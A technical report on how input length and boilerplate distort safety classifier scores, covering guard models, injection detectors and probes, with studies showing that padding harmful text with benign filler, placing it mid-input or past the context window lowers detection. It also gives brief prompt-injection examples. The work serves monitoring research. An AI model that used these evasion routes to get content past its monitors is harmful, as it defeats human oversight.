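# How Input Length and Machine-Generated Boilerplate Distort Safety Classifier Scores

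## What safety classifiers score and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is a program that reads text and returns a score or label for some risk in it: toxicity, personal data, harmful content, an attempt to jailbreak a language model, or a prompt injection. Website operators used early versions to sort readers' comments. Companies that run large language models now place classifiers before and after the model to block requests, hold back answers or send cases to a human reviewer. Developers trained and tested most of these classifiers on short prose written by people. Many now also process long documents, database records and transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that call software tools to carry out a task. Programs write much of that text, and any harmful part may be a single line among thousands. This report covers how far length and machine-written text change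 a score when the risk in the text stays the same.

### What goes in and what comes out

The best-known toxicity scorer is Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It scores comments for toxicity and, separately, for attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The toxicity score is the likelihood that a reader will perceive the text that way, according to an archived homepage, Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*. A reader is therefore more likely to perceive a comment as toxic if it scores 0.9 than if it scores 0.6, but the higher-scoring comment is not necessarily nastier. The service will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset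 Announcement and Transition Period*, but much published research relies on its scores.

Personal-data detectors return the locations of personal data in a text. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, on April 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It marks text in eight categories, including private names, phone numbers, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. In the sample email that OpenAI published with the model, it masks the names, the address and the phone number. It also masks a product launch date and a project file number, which it labels an account number. It is debatable whether the date and the file number are personal data, and therefore whether masking them counts as a hit or a false alarm.

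A guard model's input includes more than the text it judges. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that receives a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's answer, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The probability it assigned to the first token of this output can serve as a score, but not all software returns it. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3, documented under the title *Llama Guard*, returns only the verdict and codes from a list of 14 hazards.

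Some detectors treat jailbreaks and prompt injections as the same thing, which Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) criticize in *PromptShield*. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its safety training so that it produces harmful content. A prompt injection is an attempt to give a model instructions through the data it is processing. In their example, an application asks for a summary of the Declaration of Independence, but a sentence at the end of the text tells the model to ignore its instruction and output a single word. That sentence contains nothing rude or dangerous, so a toxicity scorer wouldn't be expected to flag it. An injection detector should flag it, and the application then blocks the text.

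### How the designs work

The oldest design is the regular expression, a rule that describes a pattern of characters, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits for a phone number. Its only possible results are a match or no match. A named-entity recogniser is a trained model that uses the surrounding words to label names of people, places and organisations. Like the other trained models here, it processes text as tokens, which are small units such as a short word, a piece of a longer word, a bracket or a few digits. Each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Privacy Filter, in effect a named-entity recogniser for private data, has a window of 128,000 tokens.

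Encoder classifiers usually have much shorter input windows. These are small models, often fine-tuned from Microsoft's DeBERTa, that turn a whole input into one probability per class. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors, nearly all of this type, with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. For most of them, Liu cut off any text past the window, so an attack beyond that point could not affect the score. For a few, the makers prescribe chunking, which means splitting a long input into pieces and scoring each. Chunking also requires a rule for combining the scores into one, and Liu took the highest.

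Guard models are larger. Inan and colleagues made Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Some newer guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, write out their reasoning from a policy before they give a label. OpenAI's technical report on the model, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's slowness and cost make it hard to run on all of a platform's content. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that is asked a question about the text, with no special training. Liu asked two such models whether a tool output (the text that a tool returns to an agent) tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, and used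 the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score.

An activation probe never sees the words. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, its activations, and the probe is a small classifier trained on those. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, start from the simplest form. Multiply each token's activations *x*ⱼ by a learned set of weights *w*, average over the *n* tokens, add a constant *b*, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ:

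score = σ( (1/*n*) · Σⱼ *w*·*x*ⱼ + *b* )

The probe adds almost no computation because the monitored model has already done most of it. The probe can also run while the model is answering. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token in the same pass and flag harm before the model has finished writing.

An embedding nearest-neighbour classifier scores a text by its similarity to stored examples. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for whole texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, stored the embeddings of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts. They scored each new prompt by its highest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction)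 to any stored prompt.

Operators also chain these designs. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair made fewer errors than either alone, though with wide error bars. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to one that uses more compute. Even if the second stage is sound, a first-stage score that is too high wastes compute on needless checks, and one that is too low keeps the text from reaching the better classifier.

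### Thresholds and the two ways to be wrong

To turn a score into a decision, an operator sets a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. Liu's detectors come with a default of 0.5. Suppose that a classifier reads 100 harmful and 1,000 benign inputs, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall, which many papers call the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 80 out of 90, or 89%. Papers on guard models often report either F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (here 0.84), or "unsafe recall" and "safe recall". Unsafe recall is the same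 as recall, and safe recall is 100% minus the FPR.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and FPR. Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025), a guard model, offers a coarse choice of threshold through its three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version in both modes on texts of about 250 words. Strict mode caught 88% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones, while loose mode caught 56.5% and wrongly flagged fewer than 4%.

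Researchers use AUROC to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, so random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the scores need not be calibrated. If they were, about 80% of texts scored 0.8 would be harmful. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guard systems on recall, FPR and F1 alone, partly because several commercial services don't reveal the scores that AUROC requires. They also saw no clear evidence that guard models' token probabilities are calibrated.

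A classifier can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful inputs when few false positives are allowed. If 3% of benign inputs, all from one template, score above every harmful input, and the other 97% score below every harmful input, the AUROC is 0.97. But to flag only 1% of benign inputs, the operator must set the threshold inside that top 3%, where it catches no harmful inputs. For this reason, many newer studies report recall at 1% FPR, the share of harmful inputs caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of benign ones. Alanova and colleagues measured both quantities for their English prompts. AUROC was 0.993 and recall at 1% FPR was 91.9% on one benchmark, while on another they were 0.829 and 25.6%.

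The measure has its own weakness, because it depends on only a few benign inputs. One of Liu's test sets holds 585 benign tool outputs, so a 1% FPR allows at most five false alarms, and the few highest-scoring benign outputs determine the threshold. Liu also chose the threshold on the same benign outputs used for the test, and acknowledges that this inflates the detectors' results. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand, perhaps on quite different text.

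### Why a 1% false-positive rate is high

The table above has one harmful input for every ten benign ones. Real traffic is nothing like that. Take 100,000 inputs of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and keep the same classifier, with 80% recall and 1% FPR. It flags 80 of the 100 harmful inputs. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 benign ones, which is 999. Of 1,079 flagged inputs, 80 are harmful, and precision has dropped from 89% to 7.4%. For a share π of harmful inputs, the general formula is

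precision = π·recall / ( π·recall + (1 − π)·FPR )

Even with perfect recall, precision here would reach only 9.1%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% does far more, and brings it to 44%.

Jacob and colleagues call this the base-rate problem, so they judge detectors at 0.1% FPR. At that setting, their own detector caught 65.3% of injections and Meta's PromptGuard caught 9.4%. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation. These figures are shares of all traffic, and the FPR can be at most slightly higher.

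With agents, false alarms also add up within a single task. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool outputs. At 1% FPR, a task with twenty benign outputs would be blocked 18% of the time if the errors were independent (1 − 0.99²⁰). The errors are probably correlated, because a tool that fills in a template returns almost the same text on every call, and a detector that flags the template once will tend to flag it again.

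### Score inflation and dilution

Boilerplate is text that a template or program produces, such as field names, markup, log prefixes, disclaimers and stock refusals. The table shows an invented input from an online shop's customer service agent. A classifier monitoring the agent would receive all four parts as one continuous text.

| Part | Text | What is boilerplate |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | You are a support assistant for an online shop. Never reveal account details. If you cannot help, reply: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." | All of it, including the stock refusal |
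| User sentence | My parcel still hasn't come and I'm fed up with waiting. | Nothing |
| Tool output in JSON, a common format for records | `{"order_id": "A-20417", "status": "delayed", "error": null, "delivery_note": "Leave it with the neighbour"}` | The brackets, quotation marks and field names, and the values that the shop's software filled in; the customer typed the delivery note |
| Log lines | `2026-11-03T09:14:22Z WARN job 7 not responding, sending kill signal` `2026-11-03T09:14:23Z INFO job 7 terminated` | All of it |

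The customer wrote sixteen of these words. The rest recurs across sessions with small changes, and some of it ("kill", "terminated", a refusal, a long reference number) resembles what a classifier is trained to detect.

Score inflation is a rise in the scores of benign text caused by length or boilerplate. Suppose the shop's software starts to return forty more empty fields with every order, and an injection detector's score climbs from 0.2 to 0.7 even though the input is still harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, the agent can no longer complete an ordinary task. Dilution is a fall in the score of harmful text because benign text surrounds it. If the delivery note tells the agent to refund the order twice, and the detector scores the note 0.9 on its own but 0.3 inside the full record, the attack gets through.

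The two errors call for opposite corrections, since raising the threshold reduces false positives from inflated scores but misses more harmful inputs with diluted scores. A single metric such as F1 combines both errors and can hide which one changed. AUROC can miss a distortion entirely. If a new record format adds the same amount to the scores of harmful and benign inputs, their ranking within that format and the AUROC stay the same, but the FPR at the old threshold may rise sharply.

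A changed score counts as a distortion only if the risk in the text is unchanged. If the forty new fields held customers' home addresses, a personal-data detector should give a higher score. Harmless pieces of text can also create a risk when combined. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question over a program, a word or two in each function, and told the model to put it together. A classifier should score that whole text higher than any of its fragments, because the question is harmful only once it is assembled.

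The best evidence therefore comes from pairs of inputs that differ in length or format but not in anything that affects the risk. Chen and colleagues built such pairs by placing a short labelled text inside passages from Wikipedia. They first ran each passage through several guard models and discarded any that at least one model flagged as unsafe. A single odd score is much weaker evidence. For example, PIGuard, one of Liu's encoder classifiers, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a record that contained only a confirmation of a password change. This is certainly a false positive, but we can't call it score inflation without knowing how PIGuard scores the same confirmation without the record around it.

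## Why a score can depend on length

How a classifier's score changes with length depends partly on its design, and much of that effect can be worked out with arithmetic alone. Classifiers that combine many token or chunk scores into one usually take the mean or the maximum. As inputs get longer, those that take the mean tend to miss harmful text, while those that take the maximum tend to flag benign text.

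### Means dilute

The simple probe in the previous section averages over all tokens. Suppose that, before the final squeeze by σ, harmful tokens score *h* on average and benign tokens score *b*. With *k* harmful tokens among *n*,

mean = *b* + (*k*/*n*)·(*h* − *b*)

A 200-token harmful passage makes up half of a 400-token input and 1% of a 20,000-token input. With *h* = 4, *b* = −4 and no added constant, the passage scores 0.98 on its own, the 400-token input scores 0.50, and the 20,000-token input scores 0.019. A 20,000-token input with nothing harmful in it scores 0.018.

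Averages over more tokens vary less by chance, so an operator could try a lower threshold for long inputs. But scores also vary with a document's subject and format, and averaging within one document doesn't reduce that variation, so a gap of 0.001 is useless if a change of topic moves the score by more.

The same formula predicts score inflation. As filler is added to an input, the mean token score moves toward the filler's average. If the tokens of a JSON template score +1 each, perhaps because long reference numbers resemble something in the harmful training examples, a harmless 20-token sentence that scores 0.02 on its own scores 0.68 inside 380 tokens of template. Adding more template raises the score toward a limit of 0.73.

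In an embedding nearest-neighbour classifier, this weakness arises earlier, in the embedding itself, because embedding models commonly pool the vectors of all tokens into one. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is due to length itself. Earlier work found that embeddings of long texts become hard to tell apart, and attributed this to attention, which smooths out differences as inputs grow. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) instead attributes most of the effect to changes of subject within a text, which pooling then blurs together. If that is right, a long essay on one subject should keep a distinctive embedding, whereas an agent transcript should lose it as it moves from an order record to a log file to a refund policy.

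Designers of activation probes have responded by averaging over shorter stretches. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considered six aggregation rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, two kinds of weighted average, and the maximum of rolling means, which averages within a sliding window and keeps the highest result. Kramár and colleagues used a version of the last rule with windows of ten tokens. They also tested an exponential moving average, a running score that mixes each new token's score *s*ⱼ with the previous running score:

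*E*ⱼ = 0.5·*s*ⱼ + 0.5·*E*ⱼ₋₁

The final score is the highest value that *E* reaches. If ten harmful tokens in a row all get the same score, the running score moves 99.9% of the way to it, whether the document has 400 tokens or 20,000. The probes that *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* lists for Anthropic's and Google's systems both average over short stretches, which largely prevents dilution in the aggregation step. However, any rule that ends by taking a maximum has a different problem.

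### Maxima accumulate false alarms

False alarms add up over the chunks of a document just as they do over the tool outputs in an agent's task. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of benign chunks, its errors are independent, and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the document, then the chance of a false alarm on a benign document with *n* chunks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of *p* = 0.5% per 512-token chunk, a benign 100,000-token transcript has about 196 chunks and a 63% chance of a false alarm. This chance grows with length because each added chunk can trigger a false alarm, even if the text is no more suspicious.

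Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured the effect on their own injection detector. The detector scores 15-word windows, starting a new one every five words, and keeps the highest score. They ran it on benign slices of real emails, 500 at each length, with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the per-window error rate implied by the 20-word slices (about 3.3%).

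| Words | Windows | Measured FPR | FPR if windows were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 80% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

AUROC fell only from 1.0000 at 20 words to 0.9978 at 2,000. The detector still ranked almost every attacked email above almost every benign one of the same length, but at 2,000 words it flagged every email, including the benign ones.

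The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, as they would if errors in different windows were dependent. Neighbouring windows share ten of their fifteen words, so they tend to be right or wrong together. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) points out that the formula is exact only for independent errors. Without independence, the sum of the chunk rates is still an upper limit on the rate for the whole transcript. For the 196-chunk transcript, the upper limit is 98% and the lower limit is 0.5%, which applies if the chunks all err together.

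Repeated boilerplate pulls the rate toward the lower limit, but unevenly. If each transcript consisted of one template filled in repeatedly, and one template in 200 scored above the threshold, only 0.5% of transcripts would raise a false alarm, rather than 63%. But those alarms would all come from the same few tools, and anyone using one of them would get an alarm every time. In this idealised case the exponent is the number of different templates, so a transcript with 20 of them has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm. Real templates also contain timestamps and reference numbers that change from call to call, so a template that scores just under the threshold may cross it on any call.

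An operator can compensate with a stricter threshold per chunk. For a target false-positive rate α per document, Szczepaniak and colleagues derive a per-chunk rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*n*). To keep the false-positive rate for the 196-chunk transcript at 1%, the classifier may flag only about one benign chunk in 19,500. The stricter threshold lowers recall, and the operator needs tens of thousands of benign chunks to find the right one.

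Accumulated false alarms also inflate recall. If 63% of benign transcripts trigger an alarm somewhere, a detector that cannot detect the attack will still flag about 63% of attacked transcripts through false alarms alone. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* makes the general point that, unless the individual pieces contain more evidence, checking more of them catches more attacks mainly by allowing more false alarms.

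In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) split long papers, résumés, code changes and email threads into segments and flagged an input if any segment set off the detector. For most detectors, smaller segments meant fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms. They found no segment size at which any detector did well on both.

The same accumulation affects monitors that give a verdict after every step of a model's reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), language models checked reasoning traces for errors, and an objection at any step counted against the whole trace. The false positive rate ranged from 3.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 82.2% for a small DeepSeek model. The monitors also couldn't see later steps, so accumulation may not explain all of the weaker models' false alarms. But the gap shows how much the per-step error rate matters when errors accumulate across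 steps.

### Attention spreads out

Dilution can also happen inside the model, before any explicit aggregation. Most encoder classifiers and guard models are transformers, networks in which each token gathers information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, an attention head (one of many such units in a layer) gives every token it can draw on a number *e*, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1:

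αₖ = exp(*e*ₖ/θ) / Σⱼ exp(*e*ⱼ/θ)

The head outputs the average of the tokens' vectors, using these weights. The temperature θ, usually 1, sets how sharply the weights are concentrated on tokens with high logits. Every extra token adds a positive term to the denominator, so the existing tokens' weights shrink unless their logits rise.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, turned this into a bound. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest logit, then for every token

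(1/*n*)·exp(−δ/θ) ≤ αₖ ≤ (1/*n*)·exp(δ/θ)

They also proved that δ has an upper limit for a transformer with a finite vocabulary, so the weight on any single token must fall toward zero as the number of tokens grows.

The input length at which the bound takes effect depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average δ of 5.69 across its heads. With that δ, a single token can receive at most 58% of the weight in a 512-token input and 1.5% in a 20,000-token one. But the sharpest head had a δ of 14.78, and the bound does not limit that head until the input passes 2.6 million tokens. The theorem therefore shows that a typical head cannot concentrate on a single token in a long transcript, and that the model depends on a few unusually sharp heads to do so. It does not show that a guard model must overlook one harmful line there.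 A harmful passage of 200 tokens can also collect much more weight in total than any one of its tokens.

The spreading occurs in practice. When Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a list, its first-layer heads spread their attention more evenly as the list grew. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) calls this effect attention fading and proposes a replacement for softmax. Models with the replacement put much more attention on the key tokens of long inputs. Chen and colleagues found that benign filler reduced guard models' recall far more than length itself did.

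Length also affects the outputs of attention, which averages over tokens. An average over more tokens varies less from one text to the next, so the outputs for long inputs cluster around a common value. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, proved that the outputs' variance goes to zero as length grows if tokens are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the vectors being averaged have a mean of zero. Real language violates both assumptions, so they also measured the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 100 sequences per length. For random tokens with no information about word order, the standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of tokens, so an input 100 times as long would have about a tenth of the spread. For ordinary sentences it also fell clearly, but not at exactly that rate.

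The layers after attention were trained on outputs with a wider spread than long inputs produce. To test the effect on accuracy, Li and colleagues trained a one-layer model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Accuracy was 99.6% at 16 items, 78.0% at 1,024 and 20.8% at 16,384. When they rescaled the attention outputs to keep the spread steadier, accuracy at 16,384 rose only to 22.6%, and the largest gain at any length was about five percentage points. The shrinking spread therefore probably explains only a small part of the failure, at least in this toy model.

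In a safety classifier, shrinking variance would push the scores of long texts closer together. The weights of the later layers determine whether those scores converge on a low or a high value, so we can't predict from theory alone which kind of error will increase. Training on long texts should help, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised the cost of training their probes more than tenfold.

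### Text beyond the window

Truncation is the simplest mechanism. If a classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a 20,000-token document, an attack that is equally likely to start anywhere has only about a 2.6% chance of starting inside that window. A long header or system prompt at the front pushes the rest of the text toward the cutoff, while text added after the window doesn't affect the score.

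Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation gives a context window of 512 tokens and recommends splitting longer prompts into chunks. Chunking includes the text that would otherwise fall outside the window, but it also lets false alarms accumulate again.

Machine-written text reaches the token limit sooner, because a tokeniser breaks unfamiliar strings into more pieces. In *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on language models that scan software packages for malicious code, "Hello World" takes two tokens, while `_0x50e6`, a typical name in deliberately obscured code, takes six. At those rates, 512 tokens hold about 2,800 characters of text like "Hello World" but only about 600 characters of names like `_0x50e6`. Tokenisers differ, and no real document consists only of such names, but a limit that seems generous for prose can be tight for logs full of hashes and identifiers. Guard models have much larger windows,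 so it takes a longer input to exceed them. *CASHEWS* notes that when a file is too long even for a larger window, a scanner has to split it, truncate it or skip it.

Detectors can miss an embedded attack even when none of the input is truncated. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested injection detectors with 512-token windows on attacks placed at the end of a host document. The longest input had 206 tokens and the median was 19, so each detector received every attack in full, yet still classified many as benign with high confidence. A study of longer texts needs to check token counts before it attributes misses to the window or to the classifier's judgement.

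### A threshold fits one length

Even a classifier that handles long texts well can have the wrong threshold for them. The clearest formula comes from a different task, the detection of AI-written text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, consider detectors that average a statistic over all tokens, such as how predictable each word is to a language model. The standard deviation of such an average shrinks as 1/√*n*. Suppose that an operator sets the threshold at length *n*₀ to give a false-positive rate α, and that the average score of human text does not change with length. At length *n* the rate becomes

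FPR(*n*) = 1 − Φ( *z*·√(*n*/*n*₀) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the number of standard deviations that gives a false-alarm rate of α (2.33 for 1%). A threshold set for a 1% rate gives 12.2% at a quarter of the length, 5.0% at half the length and 0.05% at twice the length. Longer benign texts should therefore cause fewer false alarms when the score is a mean, the opposite of what happens with a maximum.

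That holds only while the average score stays put. If the average for benign text is μ(*n*) at length *n*, the formula gains a second term:

FPR(*n*) = 1 − Φ( *z*·√(*n*/*n*₀) + √(ρ*n*)·(μ(*n*₀) − μ(*n*))/σ₀ )

In this version, σ₀ is the standard deviation of a single token's statistic, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is a discount for dependence between neighbouring tokens. The second term matters most for boilerplate. Suppose an operator sets the threshold for a 1% FPR on 200-token prose, and 800-token records score a fifth of σ₀ higher on average because of their markup. With ρ = 0.5, the FPR on the records is 26%. Without the shift, it would be practically zero. Averaging over more tokens makes the scores of long texts vary less, so a small, constant offset can push a large share of them over the threshold.

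Janga and Zhan found that a threshold set at one length can flag too many or too few human passages at another. They set thresholds at 200 tokens for a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5% and applied them to 10-token passages. The FPR of Binoculars, a detector whose average score for human text is the same at every length, rose to 29.4%. The FPR of a simpler detector based on log-likelihood fell to 1.0%, because its average score drops sharply on short passages. Separate thresholds for each length brought the average FPR back to 5% for every detector and length, but the rate still differed between kinds of text. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from a news collection.

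These passages had at most 200 tokens. Longer text helps a detector of AI authorship because the signs are spread over the whole text, but it mostly adds noise for a safety classifier when the harm is confined to one line.

Szczepaniak and colleagues provide a closer test, because their detector looks for a short injection and takes a maximum. They set its threshold to flag 5% of benign Enron emails, which had a median length of 200 words. The same threshold flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles (median 979 words) and 83.9% of US government reports (median 6,690 words). When they cropped every document to 100 words and reset the threshold on the cropped emails, the detector flagged between 3.6% and 8.5% of benign texts in each of the five collections. This is good evidence that length, rather than subject or style, caused most of the difference. Median length doesn't explain all of it, because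 the detector flagged 17.7% of uncropped texts from C4, a collection of web pages with a median length of only 212 words. C4 may have more very long pages, or its pages may contain more text that resembles an injection.

### Length as a shortcut

The remaining mechanism depends on the training data. If harmful examples in a training set are usually longer than benign ones, a model can lower its training error by scoring longer texts as more harmful. A test set from the same source has the same imbalance, so it won't expose the mistake.

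*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports a possible case of length dependence in fake-news detection. In a collection of 10,083 Urdu articles, the fake ones averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. Haroon fine-tuned the encoder model XLM-RoBERTa on this collection and tested it on a second one, in which real and fake articles both averaged 160 to 170 words. About half of the second collection was fake, but the model labelled 99.7% of it fake. A model trained on the second collection and tested on the first labelled 77% of the articles correctly.

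This pattern fits a length shortcut but doesn't prove one. When Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words before training, the F1 score within that collection barely fell, from 0.929 to 0.922. The model could evidently do well with little help from length, although the cut left some of the length gap between the classes because real articles averaged only 35 words. Haroon did not test the model trained on cut articles on the second collection, which would have been the decisive test. Results from a pair of English collections also give reason for doubt. A model again put nearly every article from the new collection in one class, although it read only the first 256 tokens of articles that averaged 1,127 in training. It could have learned little about their full length, so some other difference between the collections probably caused the failure.

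Length could raise or lower a safety classifier's scores, depending on its training data. If the jailbreaks in the training set are long role-play scripts and the benign prompts are short questions, the classifier may score long benign documents too high. If the toxic examples are short insults and the benign ones are full articles, it may miss abuse in long texts. Single words can also act as shortcuts, and so can format if one class contains more JSON or HTML than the other. These shortcuts are not visible in the classifier's design, so finding them requires comparing lengths and formats between the classes in the training data, or testing the classifier on matched pairs of texts.

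### Predictions for each design

The table shows which error each effect should make more common as inputs get longer. The column for the mean applies when the filler scores low; high-scoring boilerplate would cause false alarms instead. The attention column is the least certain.

| Design | Mean | Maximum, or any chunk flagged | Attention | Truncation | Threshold set on short text | Length or format shortcut |
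|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | No effect | False alarms | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Named-entity recogniser | No effect | False alarms, counted per document | Misses | Misses | False alarms, counted per document | Either |
| Encoder classifier | Misses, if it averages tokens or chunks | False alarms, if it uses chunks | Small within 512 tokens | Misses | False alarms, if it uses chunks | Either |
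| Guard model or prompted judge | Misses, if it averages chunks | False alarms, if it uses chunks | Misses | Misses, but only past a much larger window | Either | Either |
| Activation probe | Misses | False alarms | Misses | No effect of its own | Fewer false alarms with a mean, more with a maximum | Either |
| Embedding nearest neighbour | Misses | False alarms, if it uses chunks | Misses | Misses | Either | Either, depending on the stored examples |

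## Experiments that pad harmful text: guard models

If attention spreads out as inputs grow, a guard model should miss more harmful text when more benign text surrounds it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode. On average, the guards caught 73% of unsafe samples when inputs were 256 words long and 23% when they were 32,768 words long. False alarm rates changed much less, and fell for most guards.

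### How the padding test works

Chen and colleagues call their test set SafetyNIAH, after the "needle in a haystack" tests that hide one fact in a long text. They took safe and unsafe samples from 17 public benchmarks. Each sample is either a user prompt or a prompt with a model's answer. They surrounded each sample with Wikipedia text, either random or on a similar topic, to reach one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. They placed the sample at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. This gave about 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe inputs at each length.

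Chen and colleagues screened the Wikipedia passages with guard models, which helps keep the labels correct but also removes the benign passages most likely to cause false alarms. SafetyNIAH is therefore a good test of dilution but not of score inflation.

Padding makes the input longer and shrinks the harmful share of it. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues built control inputs of the same lengths without filler, by repeating an unsafe sample until it filled the whole input.

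### What happened to the two errors

The table shows six of the guards. WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI and NemotronGuard from Nvidia. PolyGuard is a multilingual guard model, unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark. An output is "unreadable" if the testing software could not extract a verdict from it.

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | FPR, 256 words | FPR, 32,768 words | Unreadable, 32,768 words |
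|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 7.9% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% | 39.7% |

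Across all 15 configurations, recall on unsafe samples fell by 50.1 percentage points on average. Safe recall (100% minus the FPR) hardly changed. Chen and colleagues give its mean change as −1.3 points, but the 15 values in their table average +1.3, so the minus sign looks like a typo.

That average is small because safe recall rose in eleven configurations and fell in four. In the eleven, the guard flagged fewer safe samples as inputs grew, and safe recall rose by 7.9 points on average. The other four all produced many unreadable outputs.

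So for most guards, padding made an "unsafe" verdict less likely for safe and unsafe samples alike. Qwen3Guard-Gen's strict and loose modes, which act as two thresholds, give a rough estimate of how much a lower threshold could recover. On 32,768-word inputs, strict mode caught only 33.5% of unsafe samples at an FPR of 4.8%, whereas on 256-word inputs, loose mode caught 56.5% at a lower FPR. At least 23 of the 54 percentage points that strict mode lost therefore reflect a poorer ability to tell safe from unsafe samples, which no threshold can restore. The rest could be a shift in the scores.

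Mean recall fell from 73% at 256 words to 61% at 1,024, 44% at 4,096, 31% at 16,384 and 23% at 32,768, so much of the loss came well before the longest inputs. Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of these averages but not of every guard. NemotronGuard V2's recall rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768, and recall for NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 rose slightly between 16,384 and 32,768 words.

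Position mattered more as inputs grew. For user prompts of 256 words, recall was 6.7 points higher when the harmful sample was at either end than when it was in between. At 16,384 words, the gap was 30.9 points. For model answers, guards did best at every length when the sample came first. An agent's tool outputs usually sit between a system prompt and later steps, so a guard given the whole transcript may be more likely to miss harmful text in them.

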